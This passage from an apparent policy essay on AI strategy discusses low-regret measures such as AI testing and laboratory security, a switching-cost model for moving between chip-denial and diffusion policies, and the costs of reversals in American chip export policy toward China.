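Some measures are worth taking even if AI never becomes a superweapon, so they can begin before any threshold is reached. Sarma and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, better testing of AI systems, continuous tracking of their capabilities, and forums for talking to other countries. Webster would keep skilled foreign workers coming, fund leading universities, and expand the energy supply. He would also have AI companies and the security services work together more closely, and would be very careful about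 tariffs on AI-related goods from trusted partners, because such tariffs raise American companies' costs.

Better security at the laboratories also belongs on this list, because it protects trade secrets if AI is a general-purpose technology and could prevent a disaster if AI is a superweapon. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. To make time for this and other safety work, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a substantial delay when a model typically stays at the top for only seven. A legal requirement for all American laboratories would spread such delays more evenly, and Amodei has called for legislation that includes mandatory security assessments before training.

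Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible forecasts. Governments should therefore start with the fastest measures. Testing agreements and stronger laboratory security can take effect within months, while new power plants and university programmes take years.

### What it costs to change course

Starting and stopping is expensive. Sarma and colleagues note that research programmes take years to mature, and that a country which keeps changing its mind can lose ground to more consistent competitors. If each switch costs S, a government should change strategy only when the expected gain is larger than S:

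switch to denial if p > (C + S) / (C + M)

switch back to diffusion if p < (C − S) / (C + M)

With M at four times C and no switching cost, both thresholds are 20%. If a switch costs half of C, the government should adopt denial above 30%, return to diffusion below 10%, and keep its current strategy in between. The gap between the thresholds keeps the government from reversing course whenever METR revises an estimate.

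American chip policy shows how switching between denial and diffusion can undermine both strategies. Washington allowed H200 sales to China in late 2025 and restricted Chinese access to American chips abroad a year later. A Chinese company that expects another reversal has good reason to buy from Huawei even while it can legally buy American chips. The United States then loses the customer, and its next embargo does less harm to China.

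Some steps are irreversible. A government can cancel an export licence, but it can't recall chips already delivered or an open-weight model already downloaded. Denial can also have permanent effects, because a Chinese chip industry that grew up under an embargo would not disappear when the embargo ended.
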